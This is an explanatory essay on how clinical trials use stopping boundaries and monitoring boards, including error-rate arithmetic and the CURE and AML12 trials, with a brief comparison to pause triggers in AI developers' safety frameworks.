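# Stopping boundaries in clinical trials and pause triggers in AI development: binding rule or guide to judgment

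## How trials are stopped early, and what AI developers have borrowed

A stopping boundary is a number that the planners of a clinical trial fix in advance; if the results reach it before the trial is complete, the plan calls for stopping. An independent committee, the monitoring board, compares the accumulating results with the boundary and usually treats a crossing as strong advice rather than an order. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the lawmakers who regulate them, have begun to write similar conditions for halting work on an AI model. Like trial statisticians since the 1970s, they must choose whether meeting the condition should stop the work automatically or require someone to decide whether to stop.

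Trials need such a number because they take so long. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get the comparison (an older treatment or a placebo), and the evidence builds up while new patients are still joining. The results may show which group is doing better before the trial ends, and from then on some patients are getting the worse treatment for little scientific benefit. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, wrote that cancer researchers generally thought it unethical and very inefficient to wait for the last patient's result before drawing any conclusion. In a survey he reported of 40 cancer trials, the median time needed to recruit the planned number of patients was over four years. Investigators in 33 of the 40 had looked at their results along the way, mostly every four to six months, but of the 38 who answered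 a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### The monitoring board

The idea of having outsiders review a trial's interim results dates from the 1960s. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended a formal committee for this purpose, because people closely involved in designing and running a trial may not be objective about worrying interim results. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to sponsors (the companies or agencies that run trials), gives this history. Most committees consist of clinicians who know the disease and at least one biostatistician. Three members can be enough. A trial with unusually high risks may add a medical ethicist, and some committees include a person who has the disease or a close relative of one.

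The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members of a trial's data monitoring committee, so their independence depends on who is excluded. The FDA advises against appointing anyone with a financial stake in the outcome, or the trial's own investigators, who might recruit differently if they knew the early trend. It is also wary of people with strong views on the treatment.

In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor do not know who is receiving which treatment, but the board can see the results by treatment group. A statistician who is independent of the sponsor prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers matters such as recruitment and dropout, and the sponsor can read it. The closed part compares outcomes between the groups, and only the board and the statistician discuss it. Some dangers can be seen only in this comparison. People with diabetes have more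 heart attacks than other people, so no single heart attack in a diabetes trial can be attributed to the drug, but an excess in the group taking it can be.

Interim results are kept secret because knowing them could affect the rest of the trial. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug regulators' standards, gives the example of a small or unfavourable early effect. Investigators and patients who heard of it might mistake it for proof that the treatment does not work. Recruitment would then fall, patients would drop out, and the final result would be unreliable. A sponsor that has not seen the interim results can also change the trial in response to outside research without anyone suspecting that those results prompted the change.

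The board can only make recommendations. Most often it recommends that the trial continue as designed, but it can also propose changes, a temporary halt to enrolment, or an end to the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision on ending the trial, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). This document is a proposed replacement for the 2006 guidance, and FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. US regulations require a board only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent.

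### Why repeated looks need a boundary

At each interim analysis, the statistician computes a Z-value, which is the observed difference between the treatments divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). If the treatment has no effect, a single test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of producing a Z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96, so using those cutoffs gives the usual 5% false-positive rate.

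Each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. Pocock calculated that if a trial stops the first time Z passes 1.96, the false-positive rate rises to 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With a thousand looks, a treatment with no effect is more likely than not to show a "significant" difference at some point, and with unlimited looks it is certain to. The rate for five looks is lower than the roughly 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) expected from five independent tests because the looks share data. The third look includes all the data from the second, so a result that is unremarkable at one look tends to be unremarkable at the next. In a simulation in the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, 19% of 10,000 trials of a treatment with no effect crossed the ordinary threshold at least once in ten looks, matching Pocock's figure. A suitably stricter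 threshold brought the share back to 5%.

Pocock thought that repeatedly checking a trial's results without correcting for it gave "the unscrupulous investigator ample scope" to announce an advance in cancer treatment. The practice also misleads honest investigators, who can end a trial on a lucky streak if they keep checking and stop when the results look good.

### Three boundaries for five looks

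The remedy is to require a Z-value above 1.96 at some or all of the looks, and there are many ways to set these stricter thresholds. In a lecture, *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines* (2022), Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who has served on several monitoring boards, compared the standard ones for a trial with five equally spaced looks. The table gives the Z-value for stopping at each look, with the two-sided p-value in brackets (the probability of a Z at least that far from zero if the treatment does nothing).

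| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 4.555 (0.000005) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 2 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 3.221 (0.0013) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.630 (0.0085) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.277 (0.0228) | 3.3 (0.001) |
| 5 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.037 (0.0417) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Two entries differ from her slide because the slide has misprints. It gives a p-value of 0.013 for the second O'Brien-Fleming look, but a Z of 3.221 corresponds to about 0.0013, the figure in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. It also gives the last O'Brien-Fleming Z as 2.0317, but the p-value next to it fits 2.037.

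The Pocock boundary sets the same threshold at every look. Wittes reads it as an instruction to stop as early as possible, and of the three boundaries it makes it easiest to end a trial on the first good results. The drawback is that a trial that runs its full course still needs a z-score of 2.413 at the final look. In Pocock's own example, a lymphoma trial, 23 of 67 patients responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to the other. The difference passes the ordinary 5% test, but with five planned looks the p-value had to be below 0.0158. It was not, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive", the kind of verdict many clinicians find hard to accept.

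The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires an enormous difference to stop a trial early on, then relaxes until the final test is barely stricter than in a trial with no interim looks. Wittes summarizes it as "don't stop early!" The limits follow a simple rule. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned information collected so far, so that *t* is 0.2 at the first of five looks. Multiplying Z by √*t* gives what Wittes calls the B-value, which on average rises in a straight line if the treatment has a steady effect. On that scale the boundary is flat: 4.555 × √0.2 and 3.221 × √0.4 are both 2.037. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the limit at each look as a constant divided by the square root of the information so far.

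*Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares the two boundaries in a trial with three looks, assuming that the treatment works exactly as well as the planners hoped and that the design has a 90% chance of detecting that effect. The trial stops at the first look 39% of the time under the Pocock boundary and 6% of the time under O'Brien-Fleming. The Pocock design needs a maximum size 15% larger than a trial without interim looks, compared with less than 2% larger for O'Brien-Fleming, but it uses fewer patients on average.

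The Haybittle-Peto boundary, the crudest, requires a Z of about 3.3 to stop a trial at any interim look, then uses the ordinary 1.96 at the end. It is less strict than O'Brien-Fleming at the first look, about as strict at the second, and much stricter at the third and fourth. Chance alone rarely produces a Z of 3.3, so the overall false-positive rate stays close to 5%, though not exactly at it. For boards that are even more reluctant to stop a trial, Wittes describes a family of boundaries that require a Z of 4 at two or three looks in a row.

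These methods assume a fixed timetable, but boards meet when their members are available. Most trials therefore use Lan and DeMets's alpha-spending function, which sets in advance how much of the permitted 5% error may be used by the time any given share of the information has been collected. At each look, the statistician calculates the boundary from the amount of error newly available. The number and timing of looks can then change during the trial, provided that the function was specified beforehand, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*.

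The best stopping boundary depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* (2005), Pocock argued that the boundary named after him is too lenient, and so is the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at its last interim look. Both allow a trial to stop at a p-value of around 0.02, which he considered too weak to change medical practice. He saw considerable merit in the Haybittle-Peto threshold of 0.001, as long as it isn't applied after only a handful of events.

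Pocock worried about exaggeration as much as outright error. A trial that stops because its results look good has probably stopped at a lucky moment, so its estimate of the benefit tends to be too high. In one simulation in the textbook chapter, with ten looks at the data and a Pocock boundary, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that reached significance was 0.53. Pocock made the same point using real trials. A review by Montori and colleagues had found that trials stopped early for benefit had a median of only 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Pocock calculated that reaching a p-value of 0.001 with so few events requires a split of about 46 to 20 between the groups. The treatment would then appear to cut the risk by 57% or more, which few treatments in any field do.

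### Success, futility and harm

The boundaries described so far are success boundaries, which guard against declaring a benefit that does not exist. A trial crosses a futility boundary when its results are so weak that it is unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. Statisticians often express this boundary as conditional power, the chance of eventual success given the results so far and an assumed effect for the rest of the trial. Stopping for futility saves money and spares patients a treatment that probably does not work. It cannot produce a false claim of benefit, but it can produce a false negative, in which a treatment that would have proved effective is abandoned. ICH recommends that futility boundaries be non-binding, so that a board can continue past one without raising the false-positive rate, because the decision may depend on side effects or other outcomes that the boundary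 leaves out.

Boards usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. FDA said in 2006 that a board may stop a trial because of a trend towards harm, even if an equally strong trend in the other direction would be too weak to establish benefit. When a trial stops for success, doctors everywhere have reason to change what they prescribe, so a mistake exposes patients far outside the trial to a useless drug. Stopping for harm mostly returns patients to the care they would have had anyway. If the alarm was false, medicine may lose a useful treatment, but waiting until the harm is beyond doubt means continuing to give volunteers something that seems to be injuring them.

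FDA allows an exception when a benefit is emerging alongside the harm, because the board may need to measure the harm more precisely before it can say which outweighs the other. Harm is also hard to specify in advance, since a trial's planners can name the outcome that would count as success but cannot list every side effect a new drug might have. If the board compares the groups on dozens of possible side effects, some will differ by chance, and the board cannot tell from any single number which differences are real.

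### Boundaries used as guidelines

None of the people who built these methods meant them to be applied automatically. Pocock wrote in 1978 that investigators could not be expected to accept a significance test as the only criterion for stopping. He thought the final decision would be subjective, though statistical evidence should be a primary factor. By 2005 he had listed more factors to consider: other measures of benefit, safety, and evidence from outside the trial, especially related trials. He wrote that stopping needs "wise judgments interpreting the totality of available evidence", and that the boundary is "only one useful objective component". His best example counts against the 0.001 threshold he preferred. In the CHARM heart-failure programme, a 24% reduction in deaths crossed that threshold at the fourth look, but the board let the programme continue, and the final reduction was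 9%.

FDA guidance takes the same view. It says that boards will usually recommend stopping when a trial crosses a success boundary but are "not obligated to do so", and that the sponsor should direct the board to use its own judgment when, for example, strong effectiveness results arrive together with a new safety concern. Boards have less freedom to recommend stopping for benefit before the boundary is reached, because stopping a trial at that point gives up control of the false-positive rate.

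A trial's test statistic, Z, may barely cross a stopping boundary while a separate committee is still checking whether some of the reported heart attacks or deaths meet the trial's definition. Wittes noted that ambiguous cases take longer to settle, so the final Z can fall back below the boundary.

Many of Wittes's colleagues dislike the words "rule" and "boundary" and would rather say "guideline". Wittes uses both terms, saying "These are boundaries" and "We use them as guidelines". The sponsor and the board agree on a boundary's exact location before either has a result to defend. A board that continues the trial past that point therefore knows that it is departing from the plan and needs reasons, which would not be true if the guideline had no fixed location.

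### The same choice for AI models

AI developers have adopted the form of this arrangement without its statistics. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to any it finds. It typically calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A pause trigger is a condition that, once met, calls for halting a model's training, testing or release. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, explains that if a model has a given capability, given protections must be in place, and that the developer delays if they are not ready. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published frameworks along these lines, though Anthropic modelled its own on the safety levels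 of biological laboratories, not on trials. The measurements are also far cruder than a Z-value. A model can seem harmless because the testers prompted it badly, or dangerous because it had memorised similar tasks, and no table gives the false-positive rate. A pause trigger can be mechanical, taking effect without anyone deciding whether it should, or discretionary, requiring someone to deliberate but leaving the outcome open. The choice between them depends on when a fixed rule protects a decision from pressure and manipulation, when it gives the wrong result because of evidence nobody foresaw, and who should hold any remaining discretion.

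## What happens to the error rates when a board overrules a boundary

A board overrules a stopping boundary when it lets a trial continue after the results have crossed that boundary. The effect on the false-positive rate depends on which boundary the results crossed. Continuing past a success boundary makes a false claim of benefit slightly less likely, because the result has to persist as more data come in. Continuing past a futility boundary gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective, and this can push the false-positive rate above its limit if the planners assumed that the trial would stop.

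A false-positive rate can be one-sided, counting only mistaken claims that the new treatment is better. The limit is then 2.5%, half of the two-sided 5%, so a single test at the end of a trial still requires a Z-value above 1.96. Anderson, Zhao and colleagues say in *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* (2023) that the one-sided rate suits most drug-company trials, because a sponsor acts very differently depending on which group is ahead.

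### Buying back the error at a success boundary

A trial with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary might have two looks, one halfway through and one at the end, and succeed if Z is above 2.80 at halfway or above 1.98 at the end. If 100,000 such trials tested a drug that does nothing, about 258 would cross the boundary at halfway and another 2,242 only at the end. That makes 2,500 false claims, or 2.5%.

Suppose the board never declares success at halfway. It continues all 258 trials that crossed the boundary and requires a Z above 1.98 at the end, as it does for every other trial. This cannot add false positives, because the plan already counted all 258 as false positives. It removes about 100 of them, the trials whose Z has fallen below 1.98 by the end. The total falls to 2,400, or 2.4%.

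More than half of the 258 still succeed at the end because a trial that has crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at halfway can succeed without any further difference between the groups. The final Z is the sum of the separate Z-values for the two halves, divided by √2. A trial with a Z of exactly 2.80 at halfway therefore finishes at 1.98 if the second half shows no difference, which is still enough for success. It fails only if the later patients do worse on the drug than on the comparison.

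Lan, Lachin and Bautista (2003), in *Over‐ruling a group sequential boundary*, proposed a way to recover the unused 0.1%. An alpha-spending plan divides the permitted error among the looks, and the halfway look in this example uses 0.26% of the 2.5%. A board that continues past the boundary gives up the claim of success it could have made there, so it can "buy back" the 0.26% and spend it at later looks. Here only the final look remains, so it gets the whole 2.5% and its critical value falls from 1.98 to 1.96. If the board will never accept a halfway success, using 1.96 at the end of every trial gives a false-positive rate of exactly 2.5%, while switching only the overruled trials to 1.96 leaves the rate at about 2.4%.

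Lan and colleagues found that with an O'Brien-Fleming-like spending function, overruling a crossed boundary and reclaiming the false-positive allowance used there for later tests has a negligible effect on both the false-positive rate and the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect of the size the planners hoped for). With a Pocock-like function, there is a small additional loss of power. In a two-look trial planned with 90% power, overruling every halfway crossing and then testing at 1.96 lowers power by about 0.1 percentage points under O'Brien-Fleming and about 0.5 under Pocock. The loss is larger under Pocock because its boundary, 2.18 at both looks, lets many more trials succeed at halfway, so more trials that would have succeeded there can fall short of 1.96 at the end.

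Lan and colleagues also offered a shortcut: after buying back the error, the statistician can use 1.96 at every remaining look. The total false-positive rate still cannot exceed 2.5%, although repeated testing at 1.96 would normally raise it. Only trials that have already crossed the boundary get the easier tests, and the plan had counted every one of those as a false positive if the drug was useless. The researchers concluded that the trial still has a stopping boundary in this sense, rather than just a guideline, because a crossing has a fixed statistical meaning and the limit on false positives holds whatever the board decides.

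The limit depends on the sponsor not using the same error twice. The table gives the false-positive rate under each of four definitions of success in a two-look trial.

| What counts as success | O'Brien-Fleming (2.80, then 1.98) | Pocock (2.18, then 2.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the boundary at either look, as planned | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Only the final result, at the planned threshold | 2.4% | 1.5% |
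| Only the final result, at 1.96 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Crossing at halfway, or a final Z above 1.96 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

In the last row, the sponsor tests every trial at 1.96 at the end but also claims success for any trial that crossed the boundary at halfway. The 1.96 threshold assumes that the halfway look could never have led to a claim. Under O'Brien-Fleming the error rate rises only slightly, because the halfway look used so little of the allowed error. Under Pocock it rises by more than a third. A sponsor that wants to use 1.96 at the end must give up the halfway claim before it sees the final data.

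So the false-positive rate gives a board almost no reason to stop at a success boundary. The reason to stop is the welfare of the patients in the comparison group, which the board has to weigh against getting a better estimate of the benefit from a longer trial.

### Binding and non-binding futility boundaries

At a futility boundary, the error rate depends on whether the planners counted on the trial stopping. For example, Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen (2005), in *On the Use of Stochastic Curtailment in Group Sequential Clinical Trials*, planned a trial of an antibody in up to 1,700 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They expected 30% of the placebo group to die within 28 days and hoped the antibody would reduce this to 23%. With no interim looks, the trial would succeed if mortality was at least 4.2 percentage points lower on the antibody, which corresponds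 to a Z of 1.96.

Emerson and colleagues considered several futility boundaries, but a simpler one makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the trial must stop if Z is below 1 at halfway, and can claim success only at the end. With 425 patients in each group at halfway, a Z of 1 means about 13 fewer deaths on the antibody. If the antibody has no effect, Z will be below 1 in 84% of trials. Some of those trials would have ended in a false positive by chance if they had continued, so stopping them all brings the false positive rate below the 2.5% allowed. The planners can therefore lower the critical value of the final test from 1.96 to 1.853, and a mortality reduction of just under 4.0 percentage points is then enough to claim success.

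The calculation depends on the trial actually stopping. With Z₁ for the halfway result and Z₂ for the final one, the chances for a useless drug are:

- P(Z₁ ≥ 1 and Z₂ > 1.853) = 2.5%, if the trial always stops when Z₁ is below 1
- P(Z₂ > 1.853) = 3.2%, if the board ignores the boundary and always continues

Because the final analysis includes the halfway data, the two Z-values have a correlation of √0.5, about 0.71. In 100,000 trials of a useless drug, about 3,190 would finish with a Z-value above 1.853. About 690 of those would have been below 1 at halfway, and these are the false positives that the futility boundary was supposed to prevent.

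Overruling the boundary only for near misses does little to limit false positives. Suppose the board stops every trial with a halfway Z below 0.5 but continues those between 0.5 and 1. It then overrules the boundary in only 15% of trials of a useless drug, but the false-positive rate still rises to about 3.0%. Of the trials that miss the boundary, those that miss it narrowly are the most likely to reach significance by chance, and a hopeful sponsor would most want to continue them.

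Statisticians call a boundary binding if the error calculation assumes that the board will obey it, as the first line does, and non-binding if the calculation leaves it out. With a non-binding boundary, the threshold for the final test stays at 1.96, and the false-positive rate is about 2.0% if the board always stops below the boundary and 2.5% if it never does. Anderson and colleagues give both calculations and note that regulators prefer the non-binding one. Because that calculation ignores every lower boundary, whether set for futility or harm, a board that continues past one cannot raise the false-positive rate above its limit.

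This freedom requires "a slightly larger sample size", according to *GSD intro*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stata. In its example, a trial with 90% power needs about 3% more patients if the boundary is non-binding, or about 50 more in a trial of 1,700. That seems a small increase for an error rate that holds even if the board overrules the boundary.

The freedom to overrule a futility boundary is worth having partly because futility is hard to measure. Conditional power changes greatly with the effect assumed for the remaining patients. If the sepsis trial has a Z of exactly 1 at halfway, its chance of passing the ordinary final test is 71% if the antibody works as well as the planners hoped, 22% if the trend so far continues, and 4% if the antibody does nothing. A rule that stops trials with less than a 30% chance of success would continue this trial under the first assumption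 and stop it under the other two. The rule that stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019 used a forecast of this kind.

Emerson and colleagues thought conditional power was a poor basis for the decision. When clinicians asked whether a trial that stopped early might have reached the opposite result at the end, Emerson and colleagues showed them how the answers conflict, and no group asked again. They preferred to judge a futility boundary by how much it reduces the trial's power and average sample size. By that standard, the halfway cutoff of 1 is rather harsh. Even if the antibody worked as well as hoped, about 9% of trials would fall below the cutoff, and most of those just below it would have succeeded if they had continued.

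The planners also cannot promise that a trial will stop, because the sponsor makes the final decision. If the stated error rate holds only when the sponsor abandons its own drug as told, it depends on the party with the most to lose. There can also be good reasons to continue, since a drug that is failing on its main outcome may help on another. But if the boundary is binding, continuing for a good reason raises the error rate as much as continuing out of wishful thinking.

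### What regulators allow

Regulators generally accept departures from a boundary, but they want the boundary and the board's freedom to depart from it settled before anyone sees results. The 2006 FDA guidance on monitoring boards lets a board continue a trial past a success boundary. The 2024 FDA draft describes the board as "guided by" a statistical monitoring plan that the board and the trial's leaders have accepted. The criteria for stopping go into the board's charter, which sets out its duties and procedures, and into the trial's statistical analysis plan. The board should recommend stopping for benefit only when the data are compelling and the risk of a false positive is acceptably low.

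The draft gives boards considerable discretion within that plan. A board can ask for analyses outside the plan, for example to judge whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of success, and for further analyses to challenge that judgment. Before a trial stops early for benefit, the board and sponsor should consider whether they know enough about safety, how long the benefit lasts, and the treatment's effect in important subgroups and on secondary outcomes. FDA advises that a board that has seen the results by treatment group should not redesign the trial, because changing an outcome or subgroup with that knowledge can itself produce a false positive.

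FDA also wants the board to keep minutes and explain any change it recommends. After the trial, the agency may ask for the minutes and the data behind each interim analysis. Outsiders can then check whether the board already had a reason to depart from the plan when it made the decision or found one afterwards.

When FDA's final guidance on adaptive designs (trials whose plans allow changes in response to interim results) came out in 2019, *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that a board's recommendations may deviate from the algorithm the planners anticipated. ICH's 1998 E9 guideline on statistical principles describes stopping boundaries as guidelines, but also warns that departing from the planned procedure can invalidate a trial's results.

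ICH's newer draft, E20, resolves much of this tension by making how strictly a board must follow the rule depend on the statistical method. ICH asks every adaptive trial to describe its anticipated rule clearly, and generally recommends methods that remain valid if the board deviates from it. The plan should then say that deviations are possible and list the factors that might lead to them. The draft gives the example of a trial that will drop the less effective of two doses halfway through. If both doses work about equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, a rule based only on effectiveness could keep the wrong dose. If a method is valid only when everyone follows the rule, the protocol must explain how important it is to follow it. ICH also wants sponsors to review the rule with the board in advance to confirm that its members understand and support it.

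Both of the newer documents are still drafts. ICH endorsed E20 for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published the ICH draft that September, marked "not for implementation". ICH finalized only one guideline at its June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. The next assembly was due in November 2026. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, so a sponsor may take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

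### How much the error rates can settle

The best argument for following a boundary strictly is that it makes a trial's properties known in advance. If the trial always stops at the boundary, statisticians can calculate its false-positive rate, its power and the average number of patients it will need. If the board uses its judgment, statisticians can still guarantee an upper limit on the false-positive rate, provided that the futility boundary is non-binding. But they cannot calculate the power, because no formula predicts how often the board will stop a trial of a treatment that works.

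Following the boundaries strictly also protects against selective stopping. Someone who wants a drug to succeed will readily accept a crossed success boundary but think of reasons to continue past a futility boundary, and those reasons may be sincere and sound sensible. If the futility boundary is non-binding, continuing past it does not raise the false-positive rate above its limit, but it still costs money and exposes more patients to a drug that probably does not work. An independent board helps because its members have less to gain from continuing.

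A boundary usually covers a single outcome. A Z-value for heart attacks does not measure bleeding, and a 2.5% limit on false claims about heart attacks does not limit the chance of approving a drug that does more harm than good. A trial that crosses the boundary can stop without exceeding its error limit, but whether it should stop also depends on things the boundary leaves out. If a treatment appears to prevent deaths but has no effect on the complications that usually lead to them, a board has reason to doubt the main result. If the benefit seems large in some patients and absent in others, stopping may leave doctors unable to tell who should get the drug.

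I find this reply convincing for success boundaries, where overruling costs so little in error and power.

Another drawback of following a rule strictly is that it can reveal interim results. If everyone knows that the sepsis trial must stop when Z is below 1 at halfway, the sponsor and the doctors can infer from its continuation that Z was at least 1. ICH warns about the same problem when a trial's size is adjusted partway through, because anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the interim effect. Continuation reveals less when the board is free to continue below the boundary.

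The reply is weaker when a board departs from the boundary without evidence about other outcomes. If it continues past a success boundary only because the main result looks too good to be true, it is applying a stricter threshold than the one it agreed to. That may still be wise, as it was in the CHARM heart-failure programme, where the early reduction in deaths later shrank. But the planners could have chosen the stricter threshold at the start, when nobody knew which treatment it would favour. By contrast, no choice of Z-value could have allowed for unexpected side effects.

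## Continuing after the success boundary was crossed: the CURE and AML12 trials

In 2000 the monitoring board of CURE, a trial of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, let the trial continue after the main result passed its success threshold. The published reason was bleeding, which the threshold did not account for. Two years earlier the board of AML12, a leukaemia trial run by Britain's Medical Research Council, had let its trial continue because the early benefit looked too large to be real. The benefit persisted in CURE but disappeared in AML12.

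### Bleeding in the CURE trial

CURE enrolled people who had just reached hospital with unstable angina or certain kinds of heart attack. All were meant to take aspirin, and they were randomly assigned to take either clopidogrel or a placebo with it for 3 to 12 months. The main outcome combined heart attack, stroke and death from cardiovascular causes. *Effects of Clopidogrel in Addition to Aspirin* (Yusuf, Zhao and Mehta, 2001) reported results for 12,562 patients in 28 countries.

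The stopping rule was a strict version of the Haybittle-Peto boundary. It required a difference of 4 standard deviations (a Z-value of 4) in the first half of the trial and 3 in the second half. The result also had to exceed the threshold at two or more consecutive looks, at least three months apart, before the board would consider stopping.

The board held two formal looks, after about a third and two-thirds of the expected events. Wittes, one of its seven members, gave the Z-values as 2.4 and 3.3. At the second look, the board also saw much more minor bleeding on clopidogrel than on placebo, and seven brain bleeds compared with one. The trial had only three months left. The board recommended continuing and did not tell the principal investigator what it had seen. The one reason given in the published report is that the board wanted a clearer idea of whether major bleeding could offset the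 benefit.

By the end, 9.3% of the clopidogrel group and 11.4% of the placebo group had had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The relative risk was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.90), and Z was about 4. There had been 7 bleeds inside the skull on clopidogrel and 5 on placebo, so the alarming imbalance had nearly disappeared. But major bleeding was still more common on clopidogrel, at 3.7% compared with 2.7% on placebo. These differences amount to about 21 fewer cardiovascular events and 10 more major bleeds for every 1,000 patients treated.

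The extra months therefore resolved the board's main concern. If the trial had stopped at 7 to 1, doctors would have had to weigh a proven benefit against an apparent sevenfold risk of bleeding in the brain. But that split was weak evidence of harm, because eight bleeds would divide at least that unevenly about 7% of the time even if clopidogrel had no effect on them.

Strokes caused by bleeding also counted towards the main outcome, so the Z of 3.3 already allowed for them. At two-thirds of the expected events, a Z of that size means a net reduction of roughly 90 events on clopidogrel. The main outcome counts a brain haemorrhage the same as a small heart attack. The board could reasonably regard the haemorrhage as worse, but six extra haemorrhages would have to be very much worse to outweigh that reduction.

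### Whether the CURE board overruled its rule

Yusuf and colleagues wrote that the result had crossed the preset boundary by the second look. It had passed the threshold of 3, but the full rule required two crossings in a row, and the result at the first look was only 2.4, below the threshold of 4. The two formal looks therefore had not met the condition for considering an early stop. A confirming look could have come no sooner than three months later, when the trial was due to finish anyway, so the rule could no longer have stopped CURE early, whatever the board thought about bleeding.

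Wittes nevertheless lists CURE as a trial that crossed its boundary and continued, alongside REWIND, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide that passed an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The difference is partly about whether "boundary" means the line on the chart, which CURE crossed, or the whole stopping rule, which the board obeyed. CURE is therefore a weaker example of a board overruling its stopping rule than it first appears.

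A small British trial of ways to prevent pressure sores is a clearer example. It compared a gel bed with a standard mattress during surgery, and its design called for stopping at any crossing of the boundary (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005, *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*). The result was over the boundary at the first look in 1995, after 181 patients, with a Z of about 3.0. The board continued the trial because its members thought that only a larger one would be convincing, and they worried that judging a sore was subjective and that the number of sores varied between hospitals.

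At the second look, Z fell to about 2.4, back inside the boundary. At the third look it was 2.9, outside the boundary again, and the board suspended recruitment. The final analysis of 446 patients was consistent with that result. A trial of fixed size would have needed 1,085 patients, so the board resolved its doubts while keeping most of the reduction in sample size.

### An implausibly large effect in AML12

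AML12 compared four courses of chemotherapy with five in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Its board reviewed the results twice in 1998, and both times the fifth course seemed to save many lives. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) gives the results as hazard ratios, which compare the death rates in the two groups. A ratio below 1 favours five courses. The hazard ratio was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.77, p = 0.003) at the first review and 0.55 (0.38 to 0.80, p = 0.002) at the second.

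The board did not recommend closing the comparison, mainly because it thought a fifth course was unlikely to cut the odds of death by 53%, or even 45%, whatever the p-values. When Wheatley and Clayton reported the results for 1,078 patients, the benefit had disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 1.09 (0.87 to 1.37, p = 0.4).

The widths of the confidence intervals imply about 65 deaths at the first review, 110 at the second and 300 in the later report. We can use these estimates to put AML12 on the same scale as CURE. The table gives the Z-value and the B-value at each stage. If the effect is steady, the B-value rises on average in a straight line. Positive values favour clopidogrel (CURE) or the fifth course (AML12).

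| | First look | Second look | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Z | 2.4 | 3.3 | about 4 |
| CURE, B-value | 1.4 | 2.7 | about 4 |
| AML12, Z | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| AML12, B-value | 1.4 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

CURE's B-values rose in an almost perfectly straight line. At the first look, AML12 had the same B-value as CURE and a higher Z, so a board could not have known from the main result alone which of the two benefits would last. By AML12's second review, a steady effect would have raised the B-value to about 2.4, but it had reached only 1.9. This shortfall hinted that the benefit might not last, but it was based on only about 45 new deaths.

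Wheatley and Clayton looked for a clinical explanation, such as a different kind of patient joining later, and found none. They concluded that chance was the most likely cause. The effect of chance would have to be large, because the 190 or so deaths after the second review must have favoured four courses, with a hazard ratio of about 1.6, to bring the overall hazard ratio up to 1.09. If the fifth course made no difference, chance favoured five courses early in the trial and four courses later. A fifth course that postponed deaths without preventing them could produce the same pattern, but that is a guess.

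Whichever explanation is right, the case supports a narrower lesson than Wheatley and Clayton's conclusion that trials should not use fixed stopping rules based on a p-value. AML12's early results would have crossed a Pocock boundary for five looks, which requires a Z of 2.4. They would not have crossed a Haybittle-Peto boundary at 3.3, or an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for a trial planned to run to 300 deaths, which would have required about 4.4 at the first review and 3.3 at the second. A board that mechanically followed either of these stricter boundaries would also have continued the trial.

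Something similar happened in a US trial of two AIDS drugs, didanosine (ddI) and zalcitabine (ddC), which Grant and colleagues also describe. By August 1991, 19 patients on ddI and 39 on ddC had died or had their disease progress, a relative risk of 2.1 with a p-value of 0.009. The board was guided by an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which required a p-value of about 0.001 to stop at that stage, and its own judgment was also to continue. At the end of the trial the counts were 157 on ddI and 152 on ddC.

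Requiring two crossings in a row, as CURE did, gives less protection than a high threshold. AML12 produced a striking result at two consecutive reviews, but more than half of the deaths in the second had already been counted in the first, so the second result rested mostly on the same evidence.

### What waiting cost the patients

Clopidogrel worked, so the placebo patients in CURE went without an effective drug for up to three more months after the second look. Over the whole trial, the placebo group had about 130 more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than it would have had at the clopidogrel group's rate. If the board met three months before follow-up ended on 6 December 2000, about a fifth of patients' total follow-up time came after that meeting, and about 25 of the extra events would be due to waiting.

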